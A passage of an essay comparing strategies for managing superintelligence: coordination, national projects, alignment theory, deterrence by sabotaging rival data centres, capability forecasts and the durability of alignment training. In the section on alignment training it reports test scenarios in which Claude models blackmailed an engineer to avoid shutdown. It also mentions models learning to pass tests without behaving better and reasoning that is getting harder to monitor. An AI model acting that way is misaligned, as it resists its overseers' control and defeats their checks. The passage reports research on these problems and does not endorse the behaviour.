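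2. That means proving, for every statement *P* about safety, that if the successor's logic proves *P*, then *P* is true.
3. If both use the same logic, Löb's theorem allows the AI to prove this only for statements it can already prove.
4. The AI can therefore approve only a successor with a weaker logic, and that successor can approve only a weaker one still.

The theorem that lets two FairBots trust each other thus prevents an AI from fully trusting a copy of its own reasoning. Researchers have found partial workarounds. Nobody builds today's AI systems out of proofs, so the result doesn't rule out Claude 7 safely building Claude 8, but it does suggest that the theory plex wants is a long way off.

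In January 2024, Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and moved its main effort to persuading governments to stop AI development. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) argues that developers need not rush ahead to learn what alignment requires, because researchers are already doing useful work on existing models. It also recommends preparing for a successful pause, during which people would have to deal with climate change and international conflict without help from superintelligent AI.

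Anyone who wants the theory first therefore also needs a ban or a long pause, which is one of the hardest agreements to get. The time might also be wasted, because researchers can't test a plan for controlling a superintelligence without building one, and plex complains that alignment researchers disagree with one another and define their terms differently. plex hoped that Tang's methods for finding common ground between citizens might help with these disagreements.

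### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a government that saw a rival about to build superintelligence would try to wreck the project first, because the rival could use the system to dominate everyone or lose control of it and get everyone killed. They call this stand-off *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already roughly describes the position of the great powers.

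A state would start by spying, then secretly sabotage training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and bomb the data centres only if all this failed. To reduce the risk of war, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make these steps clear in advance, build large data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough to know which projects are harmless. They oppose a crash programme like Aschenbrenner's because China would notice and could sabotage it.

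A government can threaten an attack without signing an agreement, so deterrence needs very little coordination to begin. Keeping it stable takes more, because both sides need roughly the same idea of what would provoke an attack, and they are unlikely to reach one without talking.

A training run that leads to superintelligence may look much like one that doesn't, whereas a nuclear explosion is unmistakable. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis would draw the line earlier, at a stage of development that outsiders can recognise. Suppose a country examines 50 of its rival's large training runs, one of which is dangerous. Its analysts recognise the dangerous run 90% of the time and raise a false alarm over each harmless one 5% of the time. On average they raise 0.9 correct alarms and 2.45 false ones, so only about 27% of their alarms are real. This uncertainty may make developers stay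 further back from the line, as defenders of deterrence can argue, but it also makes an attack on a harmless project more likely.

### Political and social theory

Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, thinks people worried about AI have thought too little about politics. In his account, they worked out ideas until about 2013, then built organisations, where it made sense to try many things and hope for a few enormous successes. Now they influence governments and whole industries. A failed start-up does little damage, but a badly designed AI law can do as much harm as a good one does good.

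Ngo draws his warning from environmentalism. He claims that environmentalists caused climate change by blocking nuclear power, and that the environmental reviews they fought for now delay clean energy. He asks his audience to take this about 80% as strongly as he puts it, but even that is too strong, because electricity and heat production accounts for only about a third of greenhouse gas emissions. He also credits the movement with directing money to solar power. Still, well-meaning people have obstructed things that would have served their own cause, and Ngo lists ways AI safety advocates could do the same. They might speed up AI by drawing attention to it, slow research into how models work by restricting open models, or centralise power over AI and so create the conditions for an AI takeover.

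He wants theories that identify the large forces at work over decades, and offers a rough one: technology lets talented people affect far more of the world than before, while bureaucracy makes it harder to get anything done. He tells people to come up with something better instead of believing it. He has since marked one piece of his evidence, a claim about the number of government employees, as incorrect.

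Research like this can begin without anyone's agreement. It can't slow AI down or punish cheating, so it doesn't replace the other plans, but it might show which of them would backfire. Kulveit and colleagues' account of why states need their citizens is arguably an example of what Ngo is asking for. But political theory draws on societies in which every participant was human. As Rost argues, some of its most basic ideas may not hold when some participants are far more capable than others, and theorists may have little time to find out which.

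### How fast capability is growing

The choice between these plans and coordination depends mostly on how fast AI improves, how far ahead the leader is, whether the effects of alignment training last, and whether defence takes fewer resources than attack. There is better evidence on the first three than on the last. Nobody has a general answer about defence, since distance may protect a star system while an engineered pathogen favours the attacker.

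METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, recently estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. That is five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*, which their organization, the AI Futures Project, wrote. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026.

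All of them now expect that, without a deliberate slowdown, a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would sooner dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI, even if it could have the best human team in the world. They put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%. Their methods give somewhat different dates for the superhuman researcher:

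| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Recent progress in AI's research judgement, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| The share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated, extended | Late 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work, extended | Mid-2028 |

These dates are less independent than they look. Most of the methods extend the same recent burst of progress, much of it at one company. The earliest date also depends on METR's estimate being correct, though METR would not have been surprised by a true rate anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. The full model also gives a later date if its runs have to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May.

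The same group had been seeing slower progress. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed. These results are compatible with METR's, because the earlier work graded what had already happened, while METR estimated how fast one company is moving now. But since the forecasts moved this far mainly because of one report, another report could reverse the change.

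Even a date two years later would leave little time for new institutions. The United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating over intermediate-range missiles in 1981 and signed their treaty in 1987. Given their forecast, Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause first and an international agreement afterwards. This order makes sense if a few companies can stop sooner than governments can draft a treaty.

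### How far ahead the leader is

The best model that anyone can download is about three months behind the best one the public can pay to use. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared scores on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December, the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. The best downloadable American model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag depends on the date of the comparison. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights were released in November, and the lag then grew by a day every day.

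Other measures give similar results. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long, but task length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. The gap seems unlikely to close smoothly, because each new closed release reopens it.

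Since the leading downloadable model is Chinese, these figures are also a rough guide to how far China is behind the United States. But they cover only published models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. An American company that kept its best system private for six months could have a much longer lead than the index shows, and a Chinese company that did the same could be closer than it appears. Theft could also eliminate a lead. If an American company builds a superhuman researcher soon, Lifland and colleagues expect China to be capable of stealing its training method and perhaps the finished model.

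According to the published figures, the American lead is much closer to the two months that worry Aschenbrenner than to the two years he would like.

### Whether alignment training lasts

Some alignment training carries over to situations quite unlike those in the training data. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested older Claude models in fictional situations that tempted them to misbehave, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations, which cut the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

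A quite different set of examples, in which an AI advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, worked better still. Training on three million tokens of these examples (a token is a short piece of text) achieved a rate of around 1%, which took about 85 million tokens of imitation tests. The model also did better on a broader audit. Another risk of training on imitation tests is that it can teach a model to pass the test without behaving better elsewhere, and then people can no longer rely on the test to detect bad behavior.

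Kutasov and colleagues also checked whether the gains survive later training. They gave small Claude models documents about Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave and why, and then put them through reinforcement learning. The improvement lasted, but this later training was also meant to make the models less harmful. plex fears that a developer training for something else, such as better research or higher profits, will accidentally wear away a good trait, and the experiment didn't cover that.

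A second project from Anthropic has the same gap. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to correct ten faults, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each, and the fixes also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that AI will help repair its successors as fast as new faults appear. However, the agents could measure their progress against public benchmarks, and no benchmark exists for a fault that nobody has thought of. The researchers also did not test whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, according to Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

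Earlier stages of training can also change what a model learns from later ones. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models can come out of identical alignment training with different values because they were first trained on different documents about how they should behave. Developers can use this to get better results, but a company that reuses last year's alignment training on a new model can't assume that the model will have the same values as last year's.

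*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026), written from inside Anthropic, is less optimistic. It says that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Checking is also becoming harder. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Lindsey's view doesn't contradict the work on ethical advice, which picked out an unusually effective method from several that did much worse.

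The dispute is mainly about later systems, not how well today's models behave. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, considers most current models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about later ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), posted under the name evhub, he says he would probably trust what Claude 3 Opus would want on reflection over what a median human would want.

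### The plans compared

For each of the four assumptions, the table below shows whether a plan could still work if that assumption turned out less favourably and the other three turned out well. The entries are judgements based on the arguments above.

| | AI improves very fast | Rivals are only months behind | Alignment training doesn't last | Attack is cheaper than defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
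| Coordination | Fails unless a pause comes first | Works | Undetermined | Fails if a dangerous party stays out |
| One national project | Works, as its lead grows | Undetermined | Fails | Undetermined, as rivals may strike early |
| World authority by consent | Fails, as it takes too long | Works | Undetermined | Works |
| Alignment theory first | Fails without a pause | Fails without a pause | Works | Undetermined |
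| Deterrence by sabotage | Undetermined | Works | Works while the threat holds | Works |
| Political and social theory | Fails, as it takes too long | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined |

Deterrence is the only plan that depends on attacks being easy, because a state can't threaten data centres it can't damage. The defences that Buterin and Drexler want would make coordination easier, but they would weaken deterrence by making sabotage harder. A government that relied on sabotage might even object to a rival protecting its own computers, as the superpowers once objected to each other's missile defences.

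plex and Tang divide over coordination in a world where alignment training doesn't last. If AI systems lose their good traits as they improve, then a pact between communities, each with its own local steward, is a pact between machines that nobody can rely on. plex expects this to fail. An agreement to stop before building such machines could still work, but they differ over how far people could safely go first, since plex doubts that Tang's stewards would stay bounded. Developers could learn something about this now by training a model for several generations on nothing but useful work, and auditing it after each one for the traits it started with.

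The value of a short lead is just as contentious. In MacAskill's example of accelerating growth, country A is one unit of time ahead of country B and becomes about 150 times as large by *t* = 2. With a lead of only a quarter of a unit, the ratio is:

$$\frac{e^{(2.25)^2}}{e^{2^2}} = e^{1.0625} \approx 2.9$$

If the unit is a year, a three-month lead makes A about three times as large as B at a point when a one-year lead would have made A overwhelming. A's advantage would keep growing, but B would have longer to copy A's methods or attack. Aschenbrenner would respond by making the lead longer. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the rival to strike before the lead becomes decisive, and the prospect of a more decisive lead gives the rival a stronger reason to strike. So fast growth makes a completed national project more valuable, but it also makes the project less likely to be completed.

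Fast growth also makes deterrence harder to judge. In the example of the 50 training runs, suppose the country waits for a second, independent team of equally accurate analysts and acts only if both teams raise the alarm. The share of alarms that are real rises from about 27% to about 87%, but the country misses the dangerous run 19% of the time instead of 10%. If a superhuman researcher could give its owner a decisive advantage within a few months, there might be no time for the second team. The country would then have to either let a possible superintelligence go ahead or attack on an alarm with only about a 27% chance of being real.
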